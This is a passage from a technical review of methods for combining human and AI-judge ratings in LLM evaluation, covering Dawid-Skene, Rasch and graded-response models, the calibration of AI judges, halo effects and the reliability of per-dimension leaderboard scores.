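One remedy is to model how hard each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes GLAD, an extension of Dawid-Skene in which the chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease)). A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also adds difficulty to Dawid-Skene, because the original model fails to reproduce patterns in real rating data. Neither change helps with a misconception that most people hold, because an item looks easy when raters agree, even if they agree on the wrong answer.

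#### Does it beat a simple vote?

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives one case where Dawid-Skene does better than a majority vote and one where it can do worse. When a few experts work among many people who answer at random, the others outvote the experts in a majority vote, but Dawid-Skene identifies the experts. When there are two types of item, Dawid-Skene can put most of its weight on workers who understand only one type, and it then mislabels the other. This second case is a risk for factual accuracy, because a rater who is good at spotting errors about football may know nothing about medicine. It is also a reason not to pool accuracy and toxicity flags in one error table.

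In benchmark studies from 2013 to 2017, Dawid-Skene was among the best methods across datasets. The gains have been smaller with AI judges. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) combined the verdicts of eight to ten small language models, and then of five larger ones, on three tasks. The models judged whether a reply in a dialogue contained a hallucination (HaluEval), whether an answer to a misleading question was true (TruthfulQA), and which of two answers a Chatbot Arena visitor had preferred. The table shows how often the combined verdict was correct.

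| Task and judges | Mean probability | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, small | 76.3% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| HaluEval, larger | 81.1% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| TruthfulQA, small | 68.1% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| TruthfulQA, larger | 83.9% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, small | 63.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, larger | 70.7% | 70.6% | 70.6% |

Dawid-Skene never beat the majority vote by a full percentage point, and the plain mean beat both in three of the six rows. Dawid-Skene's best result, on Chatbot Arena with small judges, came partly from correcting for some of the weaker judges, which kept choosing whichever answer came first. When Sun and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts, its advantage over the majority vote fell from 0.8 to 0.1 points, and the mean beat both. Switching to better judges raised accuracy far more than changing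 how their answers were combined.

Sun and colleagues' own method also uses a small language model to account for the wording of each question. The method beat the majority vote by 4.9 points on HaluEval with small judges, but by only 0.5 points on Chatbot Arena, where Dawid-Skene did slightly better.

Five-point scales are harder to handle because each rater's table then has five rows and five columns, which leaves 20 separate numbers to estimate, and a crowd rater may score only a few dozen outputs. The model also doesn't use the order of the scale, so when the correct score is 5, a 4 counts as no closer than a 1.

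### Harsh and lenient raters: the many-facet Rasch model

Examiners who mark essays have the same trouble with five-point scales, and the statisticians who study tests have a model for it. The many-facet Rasch model replaces the error table with one number for each rater, the rater's severity. It describes the choice between two neighbouring points on the scale, k and k − 1:

ln(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

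Quality describes the output, while difficulty describes the question on the form, since raters may give top marks more freely for clarity than for completeness. The threshold measures how hard it is to get from one point on the rating scale to the next. All four quantities, including the rater's harshness, are measured in log-odds, so a harsh rater and a demanding question lower a score in the same way.

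Suppose an output has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the rater gives the higher of the two categories 82% of the time. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0, so the rater gives the same output the higher category 50% of the time. If the lenient rater judged one model's answers and the harsh rater judged an equally good model's answers, a leaderboard would show a gap of 32 percentage points between the models.

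On longer scales, the equation applies at each step. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the two thresholds are −1 and 1. The lenient rater then has a 3% chance of giving the output a 1, a 37% chance of giving it a 2 and a 60% chance of giving it a 3, for an average of 2.57. The harsh rater's chances are 21%, 58% and 21%, for an average of 2.

#### Raters have to overlap

To estimate raters' severity, researchers need raters whose work overlaps. If one group rates only chatbot A and another group rates only chatbot B, a low score for B could mean that B is bad or that its raters are harsh, and researchers can't determine which from those scores, whatever statistical model they use.

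In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built the overlap into a study in which 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker answered ten questions about each comment in a batch of 26, six of which came from a shared reference set. The researchers put the other comments into small groups and spread each group over several batches, so that chains of shared comments connected all the workers. The job paid $7 and took a median of 49 minutes, or nearly two minutes per comment.

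Their questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide, and the model combined the answers into one hate speech score. The word "severity" can mislead here, because severe raters give low scores. On a scale of hatefulness, a low score means "not hateful", so the severe raters were the ones who were more tolerant of the comments.

Kennedy and colleagues report 94% reliability for both the comment scores and the differences in severity between workers. They also argue that raters need not agree as long as each applies a steady standard, since two people with very different severities should give the same comment different ratings. This removes one of the main reasons for distrusting crowds on toxicity, where low agreement is normal. But raters can still all make the same mistake. The model estimates each rater's severity relative to the others, so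 if the entire crowd overlooks a certain kind of slur, comments containing it will get low scores and every rater's severity will look normal.

#### Checking whether raters use the scale properly

The Rasch model can also be used to check the scale. The thresholds should rise from one point to the next, because "strongly agree" should require more of the measured quality than "agree". *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied this check to ratings of comments from the same hate speech collection by nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The thresholds did not rise in order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The AI raters still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so a study that reported only agreement would have missed the problem.

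The human data had a similar fault. The collection's builders had offered five answer options on genocide, found the thresholds out of order, and merged the options into two. A five-point scale for toxicity may well have the same problem at its extreme end, where raters have few examples.

Sachdeva and Boudol then placed the AI raters on the human scale, keeping the comment scores and question difficulties from the human data and estimating only the severities and thresholds. All nine AI raters were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. But a single severity score did not describe each rater well. All nine applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their severity predicted, while most identified dehumanisation, violence and genocide less readily than predicted. Of the 90 combinations of rater and question, 30 differed significantly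 from the statistical model's predictions.

Severity also depended on whom a comment was about. All nine AI raters were more likely to see hatefulness in comments aimed at Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and they were generally less likely to see it in comments aimed at gay people. Anyone who corrects ratings for severity should run the same check on human raters, because subtracting one number from all of a person's scores can't correct for severity that changes with the dimension or the subject.

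### Adjusting a ranking of summarisers

The practical question is whether such corrections change a ranking of AI systems. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) tried the many-facet Rasch model on data that OpenAI had released from an early experiment in training summarisers. In these data, 15 trained raters made 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 systems, counting human writers and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences. Raters scored factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. Accuracy meant that the summary matched the article.

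Trained raters did not agree especially well. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 5 against a 7 counts four times as much as a 6 against a 7. On the 371 summaries that at least two people rated, kappa was .31 for coherence, .47 for overall quality, .48 for coverage and .50 for factual accuracy. Exact agreement on accuracy was 68.5%. Most raters gave many 7s, and such skewed ratings lower kappa.

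Three of the raters tended to be harsh and three lenient. One of the harsh ones, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. The model version used here gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can distinguish a rater who avoids the extremes from one who is only strict.

The adjustment changed the top of the ranking but left the weakest models at the bottom. By raw average, the best AI model was T5, which has 11 billion parameters, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback, one with only 1.3 billion parameters, ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human writers.

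Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. That explanation fits the data poorly, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on. A harsh rater should therefore have lowered every system's scores by a similar amount, with little effect on the order. The order more likely changed because the researchers fitted the model to each system separately, after a joint version proved impossible to estimate. This allowed a rater's estimated severity to differ from one system to the next. If Rater 10 gave the human-feedback summaries low scores because they had real faults, the separate fits could treat those low scores as harshness and adjust them upward.

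There is also no outside standard, such as a count of errors in each summary, for checking which order is right. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept, but it does show that the choice of aggregation method can change which model comes first. A leaderboard should therefore publish its raw averages next to any adjusted scores.

The model also treats accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality as four measures of a single underlying quality, so it doesn't produce the separate scores that a per-dimension leaderboard needs. Suppose a rater gives one summary 7 for accuracy and 3 for coherence, and another 3 for accuracy and 7 for coherence, with the other two scores equal. Both summaries get the same estimated quality, because a Rasch model uses only the total. To score each dimension separately, researchers must fit the model to each dimension's ratings alone or use a model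 with several qualities per output.

Fitting a separate model to each dimension is simple, and it can account for a rater who is harsh about accuracy but lenient about tone. But each model uses only a fraction of the data, which matters when most raters have scored just a few dozen outputs.

### Several dimensions in one model: AGORA

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, published a joint model in December 2026. It gives each output a separate quality for every dimension, and it gives each judge a separate set of numbers for every dimension too. The chance that a judge's rating is at least k is:

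1 / (1 + e^−(reliability × quality − threshold for k))

This is the graded-response model, which also comes from educational testing. Its thresholds account for a judge's leniency, as severity does in the Rasch model. It adds reliability, which is how sharply a judge's ratings rise with quality. If the threshold for a rating of 4 is 0, a judge with a reliability of 2 gives at least a 4 to an output one unit below average 12% of the time, and to an output one unit above average 88% of the time. For a judge with a reliability of 0.2, the figures are 45% and 55%, so this judge's ratings give almost no information about quality.

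AGORA weights ratings roughly by the square of the judge's reliability. Other things being equal, a judge who is ten times as reliable as another has about 100 times the influence. The same judge can have a high weight on coherence and a low one on relevance. On a five-point scale, AGORA has five parameters for each judge on each dimension (one reliability and four thresholds), while Dawid-Skene has 20. Ahn estimates everything from the ratings alone, using a version of Dawid-Skene's two-step procedure.

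A correlation matrix links the dimensions. This table shows how closely each pair goes together across outputs. If two dimensions have a correlation of 0.6 and an output is one unit above average on the first, the best guess for the second, before anyone has rated it, is 0.6 units above average. Ratings on the second dimension then raise or lower that estimate.

Ahn tested the method on three collections that already had human ratings: the news summaries in SummEval, the dialogue replies in Topical-Chat, and WMT22, a set of English-to-German translations. Ahn randomly drew a panel of five AI judges from ten models 100 times, and the panels scored every item on every dimension. The table gives the average rank correlation between the combined scores and the human ratings, where 1 means an identical order.

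| Collection and items used | Mean | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, 50 | .518 | .514 | .545 |
| SummEval, all 1,600 | .543 | .561 | .568 |
| Topical-Chat, 50 | .715 | .702 | .728 |
| Topical-Chat, all 360 | .703 | .717 | .729 |
| WMT22, 50 | .441 | .420 | .450 |
| WMT22, all 19,725 | .434 | .438 | .439 |

AGORA came first in every row, and on the two collections with several dimensions it beat the mean in at least 96% of the panels. Dawid-Skene did worse than the mean with 50 items but better with the full sets, as one would expect from a method that has to estimate so many numbers.

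The improvements are small, however, and a much simpler rule achieves most of them. Ahn also tried dropping the judge who agreed least with the others and averaging the remaining four, which a team could do without a statistician. With 50 items, this scored .538 on SummEval and .452 on WMT22, where it was slightly above AGORA.

AGORA's advantage over the mean depends on how much the judges differ. Ahn proves, for a simplified version of the model with small differences between judges, that the number of items AGORA needs to beat the mean falls with the square of the variation in reliability, so doubling the variation cuts that number to about a quarter. In simulations with widely varying judges, AGORA beat the mean at least 93% of the time with 25 items. Reliability probably varies more in crowds, which mix careful readers with people who click at random, than in panels of language models,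 so the method could help more with crowds.

That remains a guess, because Ahn tested AGORA only on AI judges. Each judge rated every item, whereas a crowd rater sees only a small share of them. Five numbers per dimension is still a lot to estimate from someone who has scored 20 answers. None of the three collections was made to measure toxicity or emotional intelligence.

The correlation matrix can let ratings on one dimension distort the score on another. Suppose politeness and accuracy usually go together in a set of chatbot answers, and one chatbot is always polite but often invents facts. When accuracy ratings are few, the statistical model will raise that chatbot's accuracy score because it is polite. The correlation may not be real, since a halo effect would produce the same pattern in the ratings. In Ahn's tests on SummEval and Topical-Chat, leaving out the matrix and treating each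 dimension independently lowered correlation by between .004 and .011. That loss is acceptable for a leaderboard meant to show where the dimensions differ.

AGORA also shares the basic weakness of Dawid-Skene. It rates a judge as highly reliable when the judge follows the pattern in the whole panel's ratings, so a bias that all the judges share ends up in the scores, as Ahn acknowledges. Only information from outside the panel can correct that bias.

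### Calibrating AI judges on a few human labels

Human ratings can supply that outside information, but they are expensive. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on a large number of AI ratings and use a small number of human ratings to correct them. Most of the team is at Google DeepMind.

One method describes each model, prompt and rater with ten numbers. A model's numbers are its strengths on ten unnamed factors, a prompt's numbers are how much it requires each factor, and a rater's numbers are how much the rater cares about each. To predict how well a rater will think a model does on a prompt, the method multiplies the three numbers for each factor and adds the ten products.

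An example with two factors shows why this helps. Chatbot A has strengths of 2 and 0, chatbot B has strengths of 0 and 2, and the prompt demands 1 of each. An AI judge with weights of 0.2 and 1 gives A a total of 0.4 and B a total of 2. People with weights of 1 and 0.2 give A a total of 2 and B a total of 0.4. The AI judge ranks the chatbots in the wrong order, but its ratings still show how the two differ, so only the weights need to change.

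The researchers therefore fit the model in two stages. They first use the AI ratings to estimate the numbers for models, prompts and AI judges. They then hold the models' and prompts' numbers fixed and use the human ratings to estimate a single set of human weights and the cut-off points between categories. A few hundred human ratings can be enough to estimate so few unknowns. The same approach works for scores and for pairwise comparisons, where the prediction depends on the difference between two models' totals.

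#### What a tenth of the human ratings can do

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: about 18,000 human comparisons of pictures from four image generators (Gecko), 2,780 human scores of answers from four language models (BigGen Bench), and nearly 5,000 votes on ten language models from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Overall, the method predicted held-out human ratings better than methods that relied on human ratings alone. On Gecko, where each prompt had several human ratings, a human-only method also did well once it had enough ratings.

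The method could still rank models within narrow categories of prompts when it used only 10% of the human ratings (about 278 scores for BigGen Bench). On Gecko, for example, the data showed no clear difference between the image generators Imagen and SDXL on one category of prompts that combined several elements, but Imagen was clearly worse on another that tested counting. The researchers also withheld every human rating for a model and predicted its average human score, and the predictions were close to the real averages.

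Some of the finer results need caution. Using all the LMArena votes, Maia Polo and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3 70B is better than the generally stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 7.8% of prompts, and that the data do not separate the two on another 25%. But each prompt had only one vote, and most prompts had never been given to these two models. Even if two models were equal, about 5% of prompts would show a significant difference by chance. The error margins can also be too narrow. In simulations with 500 prompts and 500 human ratings, 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 92% of the time. A slower way of calculating the intervals largely fixed this.

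The human ratings protect against some biases that would make AGORA fail. In another simulation, 20 artificial judges shared a bias that pulled them away from human opinion. As long as the judges also differed from one another, the method recovered the human view, even when the shared bias pointed in the opposite direction, because the human weights can be negative. Errors grew to as much as twice the normal level when the judges were nearly identical and also disagreed with people, so asking the same language model the same question 20 times would be a poor way to build a panel.

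#### Whatever the people got wrong stays in

The method treats human ratings as the standard, so it reproduces any fault they contain. If LMArena visitors prefer longer answers with a few errors to short correct ones, as Wu and Aji's raters did, calibration will make the system score longer answers higher and give less weight to any AI judge that correctly penalised the errors. The scores will estimate visitors' preferences more precisely, but they will not measure accuracy any better.

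It also combines all the people into one human rater with one set of weights, so differences in severity and disagreements between groups disappear. Maia Polo and colleagues break results down in great detail, but by prompt. A category such as "counting" or "multi-step reasoning" is a kind of task, and a model's score in it still mixes accuracy with everything else that people like.

The mathematics doesn't require the human ratings to be overall preferences, though. Researchers could ask human raters only about factual accuracy and calibrate the AI judges to those answers, then do the same with different raters for toxicity and emotional intelligence. Each set of human ratings could be small, so researchers could pay raters to spend twenty minutes checking an answer against sources, which no study could afford for every output. Maia Polo and colleagues did not try this. They advise against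 using the method where a machine can verify the answer directly, as with code that comes with tests, because human and AI judgments would add nothing to the test result.

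## Do raters tell the dimensions apart?

Collecting accuracy ratings separately from toxicity ratings is worthwhile only if raters answer the two questions differently. Outputs that score well on one dimension usually score well on the others too. One explanation is that good models are good at many things, so a large, carefully trained chatbot will probably get more facts right and reply more tactfully than a small one. The other is the halo effect, described by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920, in which a rater's general impression affects every score.

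Both explanations predict correlated ratings, so a correlation can't show which is right. Differences in rater severity can also produce one. If half the raters give mostly 5s and the other half mostly 3s, accuracy and tone scores will be correlated across the pooled ratings, even if each rater judges the two qualities independently. Better evidence comes from comparing crowds with experts, having different people rate each quality, or changing one quality of an answer and checking whether ratings of the others change.

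### The HUMAINE pilot: from 30 questions to four

Petrova and colleagues built HUMAINE, a leaderboard where Prolific participants compare models on several dimensions. To choose the dimensions, they ran a pilot with 514 people who matched the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, following up on a job application and understanding day trading. They used a different language model for each task, then rated the experience on 30 questions.

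Seven questions covered broad categories such as helpfulness and trustworthiness, 21 covered narrower qualities within those categories, and two stood alone. Accuracy was one of the narrower qualities, under "understanding". A single question covered empathy, honesty and fairness together.

The researchers expected to find five factors behind the answers: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. They tested this with confirmatory factor analysis, which treats the answers to several questions as imperfect measures of one hidden quality and estimates how strongly the hidden qualities correlate. Some of the estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation, including 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning.

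Such figures can arise because factor analysis corrects for measurement error. Random errors weaken the correlation between two scores, and the simplest correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.91, the corrected figure is 0.91 / 0.90, or 1.01. In practice, a value that high means the participants' answers gave no grounds for treating effectiveness and reasoning as separate qualities.

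Petrova and colleagues concluded that participants do not seem to make fine distinctions between many of the concepts. They settled on four dimensions: core task performance and reasoning; interaction fluidity and adaptiveness; communication style and presentation; and trust, ethics and safety. Neither factual accuracy nor emotional intelligence has its own dimension. The division also involved some judgement, since the researchers kept adaptiveness in a separate dimension even though they write that it had merged with effectiveness and reasoning. Models' ranks did differ between the four dimensions in the main study.

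The pilot can't show why the answers were so closely related. Participants who liked their meal plan may have given it higher ratings on everything, or the better models may really have done better on everything.

#### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

To support the four dimensions, Petrova and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a group of questions gives the same result. (It is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.) The values ran from 0.893 for communication style to 0.969 for core task performance. For k questions with equal spread and an average correlation of r, the formula is:

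alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha uses only the correlations between questions in the same group, so it would be the same even if those questions correlated just as strongly with questions in another group.

The four dimensions use 28 of the pilot's questions, in two groups of eight and two of six. Suppose all 28 correlated with one another at 0.6 because every answer reflected one general impression. A group of eight would have an alpha of 4.8 / 5.2, or 0.92, and a group of six would have an alpha of 3.6 / 4, or 0.90. All four alphas would be above 0.89 even if the questions were assigned to these groups at random.

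Researchers can show that the dimensions are distinct only if questions correlate more strongly within groups than between them. Petrova and colleagues do not report how closely the final four correlate.

### Experts and crowds on the same summaries

In *SummEval*, three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary on the same form, which showed all four criteria side by side. If the four scores were correlated only because good summaries are good in every respect, the correlations should be about as strong in both groups.

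In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) write that the crowd rated the four criteria "almost interchangeably" while the experts separated them. On fluency, Krippendorff's alpha between the crowd and the experts was −0.39, worse than chance. Some of that disagreement may come from one group scoring lower throughout, which also reduces alpha.

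*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyzed the same ratings and found a smaller difference, with an average correlation between criteria of 0.543 for the crowd and 0.438 for the experts. The paper calls the halo "mildly real" but far too weak to explain why crowd ratings differ from expert ratings. If crowd workers had simply rated overall quality four times, their scores should have followed the experts' overall score even where they missed the specific criterion.

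Neither number measures the halo effect directly. The experts' 0.438 may include some halo effect too, since they filled in the same form. Random errors also lower correlations, so careless raters could have a strong halo effect and still show a correlation of only 0.54. The comparison does support the conclusion that the crowd distinguished the criteria less well than the experts did.

A low correlation doesn't prove careful judgement either. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a small study of Google's Gemini models, five people rated 73 responses for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for refusal, and did not distinguish between the two. An AI judge's sycophancy and refusal scores for the same responses had a correlation of just 0.07. The judge may have distinguished between them better, but scoring one quality at random would also produce a correlation near zero. The human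 raters also knew the study's hypotheses, and its conclusions do not rest on their ratings.

Some AI judges' internal activity distinguishes the criteria better than their scores do. Haldar and colleagues recorded the internal activity of two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, while the models scored the summaries. The patterns that tracked expert ratings differed by criterion. On fluency, Gemma 3's scores had an alpha of −0.42 with the experts' ratings, while a simple statistical model that predicted those ratings from Gemma 3's internal activity reached 0.56. The statistical model had the advantage of being trained on expert ratings, and it may have learned to recognise particular summarisers or articles, because the same ones appeared in both the training and test data.

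### A different rater for each question

If one person's general impression links the scores, giving each question to a different person should weaken the link. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) tested this on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, with 50 reviews and 36 personal profiles. For each text, the researchers published five tasks that each asked about one criterion, and a sixth that asked about all five. They opened the combined task only after the others had closed, so that nobody doing a single-criterion task would have the other four in mind. They report that rating several criteria at once introduced bias between the criteria.

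Having different people rate accuracy and tone removes only part of the halo effect. One person's good mood can no longer raise both scores, but the same polished opening paragraph can impress both raters, and each may then give a higher score for the quality they are rating. Any remaining correlation between the scores could still come from this shared impression.

### True answers to the wrong question

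A more direct test is to make an answer worse without making it less true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this as part of a larger experiment in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had Prolific workers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. These included factual mistakes, harmful content, self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance and refusal of a reasonable request. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models of the time or taken from the original collections.

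As an attention check, the researchers sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. For example, a request for a sloe gin recipe might be followed by instructions for cleaning a bicycle chain, which are accurate but useless to the person who asked. Under the guidelines, raters had to judge facts regardless of the request, look them up on Wikipedia or Google, and pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality.

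Raters rightly marked the swapped answers as less relevant. But they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the originals, although the swap had not made the facts any less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decide early that a response is bad and then expect it to contain errors. Some raters may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "not the right answer", despite the guidelines.

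Raters did not, however, mark the swapped answers as more repetitive or as refusals. Readers can notice repetition without the search that checking a fact requires. General impressions may therefore influence ratings most when checking takes effort, which would make ratings of factual accuracy especially vulnerable.

#### What the overall score picked up

A separate group of workers gave the same 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues used lasso regression to predict these scores from the error flags. This method gives each kind of error a weight and sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each weight is the expected drop in the overall score when that error is present.

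Six of the ten kinds of error had some weight. Refusals had the most, and factual errors had much less. Rarity does not explain the difference, because refusals were rarer than factual errors for all four models and for the original texts. Rater agreement may explain some of it, because inconsistent flags are poor predictors, and agreement (Gwet's AC1) was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Harmful content had no weight, but it appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so people may still mind harmful answers.

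The workers who checked for errors also gave an overall score after finishing the checklist. For almost every kind of error, their scores correlated more strongly with the flags than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning the checklist changed what people paid attention to. Some of the difference would occur without priming, because a rater who has just found an error knows about it and another rater may have missed it. A study of people's unprompted preferences should still collect them from raters who haven't seen the checklist.

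### Residual halo, and why its size varies

Essay marking shows how misleading raw correlations can be. A student who organises an essay well will often write good sentences too, so even a perfect examiner would give correlated marks. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit published in August, tried to measure the halo effect in AI and human examiners after removing this real relationship. The calculation has three steps:

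1. Use a many-facet Rasch model to predict each mark.
2. Subtract the predicted mark from the actual one. The remainder is the residual.
3. For each examiner, correlate the residuals for different criteria across all the essays.

If an examiner marks one essay above the prediction on organisation, ideas and grammar, and another below it on all three, the residuals will be correlated across the three, a pattern called residual halo.

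In Sunkavalli's first comparison, the AI judges seemed to have more residual halo than people. Twelve judges averaged 0.26 on Brazilian exam essays, while trained human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 on two sets of American essays. Sunkavalli then had 11 AI judges mark the American essays on the criteria the human raters had used, and fitted one model to all the marks in each set. The human raters' residual halo rose to between 0.36 and 0.59, although their marks had not changed. In each set, the halo of the human rater with the stronger halo now matched or exceeded every AI judge's.

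This probably happens because the model estimates an essay's quality from the marks of everyone on the panel. Suppose examiner A marks an essay one point higher than examiner B on every criterion. If estimated quality is roughly the average mark, then on a panel of two it falls halfway between their marks, and A's residuals are +0.5. Adding 11 AI judges who give the same marks as B moves the average close to B's mark, and A's residuals grow to about +0.92. A's general impression of the essay is then larger relative to the random error in the residuals, so they correlate more strongly across criteria.

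Residual halo figures are therefore comparable only when the panel, the essays and the criteria are the same. They also leave out any impression the whole panel shares. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether AI judges or people show the stronger halo effect.

The audit also tested a remedy, in which six of the cheaper AI judges marked each criterion in a separate call, with no record of their other marks. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a drop. The closest equivalent in a crowd study is to have a different group of people rate each dimension.

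### Correlations between conversations and between models

Leaderboards publish averages, which can be much more closely correlated across dimensions than individual ratings are. In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), 776 people each talked to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes, then rated overall satisfaction, speech understanding, naturalness, response quality and task effectiveness from 1 to 6. The correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.79 across individual conversations and from 0.95 to 0.99 across the seven models' averages.

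Gan and colleagues explain that averaging removes the variation between individual conversations, and that there were only seven models. The models also differed widely in ability. One model ranked first on all five ratings, another ranked last on all five, and only two pairs of neighbouring models ever swapped places. The correlations could be much lower among closely matched models.

But averaging cannot remove a halo effect. If a robotic voice lowers an assistant's score by half a point on every question, it also lowers every average by half a point. One part of the study suggests that something like this happened. In some tasks, such as booking a flight, software counted the steps completed and displayed the progress on the participant's screen. GPT-4o mini's audio version completed 56% of the steps and Qwen3-Omni 37%, yet participants rated GPT-4o mini slightly lower for task effectiveness,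 at 3.80 against 3.93.

The gap between the two ratings is well within the margin of error, but one would expect a lead of 19 percentage points to produce a higher rating. GPT-4o mini's audio version also scored lower on overall satisfaction, and about 31% of the complaints about it mentioned an inconsistent voice or language. Frustration with the voice may have lowered the effectiveness rating. Participants could also have legitimately marked the audio version down, because the question covered efficiency as well as success.

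Other evidence shows that halo doesn't fully explain people's ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public collection of chats in which 1,396 crowd workers stated how much they valued seven qualities and then rated answers from 21 models. Models that participants perceived as strong on one quality tended to do well on all seven. But people who cared more than usual about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on it. This pattern held after the researchers removed each model's average across the seven qualities, and it disappeared when they paired people's priorities with the wrong qualities, so a general impression alone could not have produced it.

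The crowd's average for each dimension therefore contained some distinct information, though not necessarily about the quality being rated. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as more "factual and informative", while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. Longer answers may be more informative, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

### Reliable scores can give an unreliable profile

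People use separate scores to describe a model's strengths and weaknesses, such as being accurate but tactless. That description depends on the difference between two scores, and that difference can be far less reliable than either score.

Suppose accuracy and emotional intelligence each have a reliability of 0.8, and the two scores correlate at 0.7 across models. Set the variance of each score to 1. Of that, 0.8 reflects real differences between models and 0.2 is error. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7, or 0.6. If the errors in the two scores are independent, they add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for real differences. The reliability of the difference is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. When both scores have the same reliability and spread, this simplifies to:

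reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what they have in common, which is largely real, but keeps the errors from both. If a chatbot scores 58 for accuracy and 50 for emotional intelligence, on scales where the average model gets 50, the best estimate of the real gap is a third of the observed eight points, or a little under three.

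More ratings raise reliability, but slowly. The correlation also rises, because random error weakens it less. The table treats the extra ratings as independent of the earlier ones.

| Ratings, compared with the original number | Reliability of each score | Correlation between scores | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 2 times | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
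| 4 times | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 8 times | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The difference between the two scores needs eight times as many ratings to become as reliable as each score was at the start. The highest correlation among Gan and colleagues' model averages is 0.99. At that correlation, the difference between two scores that each have a reliability of 0.995 would have a reliability of only 0.5.

The halo effect can make the difference between two scores more reliable than the formula predicts. If a rater's general impression adds the same error to both scores, subtracting one from the other cancels it. In the first example, if 0.1 of the correlation came from shared error, the reliability of the difference would be 0.67 rather than 0.33. Researchers can check the reliability without the formula by splitting the raters into two random groups, calculating the gap between each model's two scores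 in both groups, and seeing how well the gaps match. A leaderboard that publishes profiles should also give a margin of error for each gap, since the margins for the separate scores don't show how uncertain the gap is.

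## Can a crowd judge factual accuracy?

Crowd raters are poor at finding errors in a whole chatbot answer when they have only a minute or two and nothing to check it against. They do much better with news headlines if researchers average the ratings of ten or twenty people. Leaderboards normally have raters judge whole answers, so a crowd's accuracy score may mostly reflect how long or how confident the answers were.

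### Answers with planted errors

The experiment by Wu and Aji, published in 2025 using models from 2023, is a direct test because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. They started with 80 questions already widely used to test chatbots. They dropped those on coding, mathematics, estimation, role play and creative writing, which left 40 whose answers most adults could judge.

GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question. One was correct, three contained factual errors, and two were factually correct but imitated an English learner's spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those that lacked the requested mistakes.

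Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for 40 questions makes 5,280 comparisons. A crowd of 377 Mechanical Turk workers made an average of 14 comparisons each, so each comparison got one vote and each kind of answer was in 880 comparisons. All the workers had completed more than 5,000 tasks on the platform with a success rate of at least 99%.

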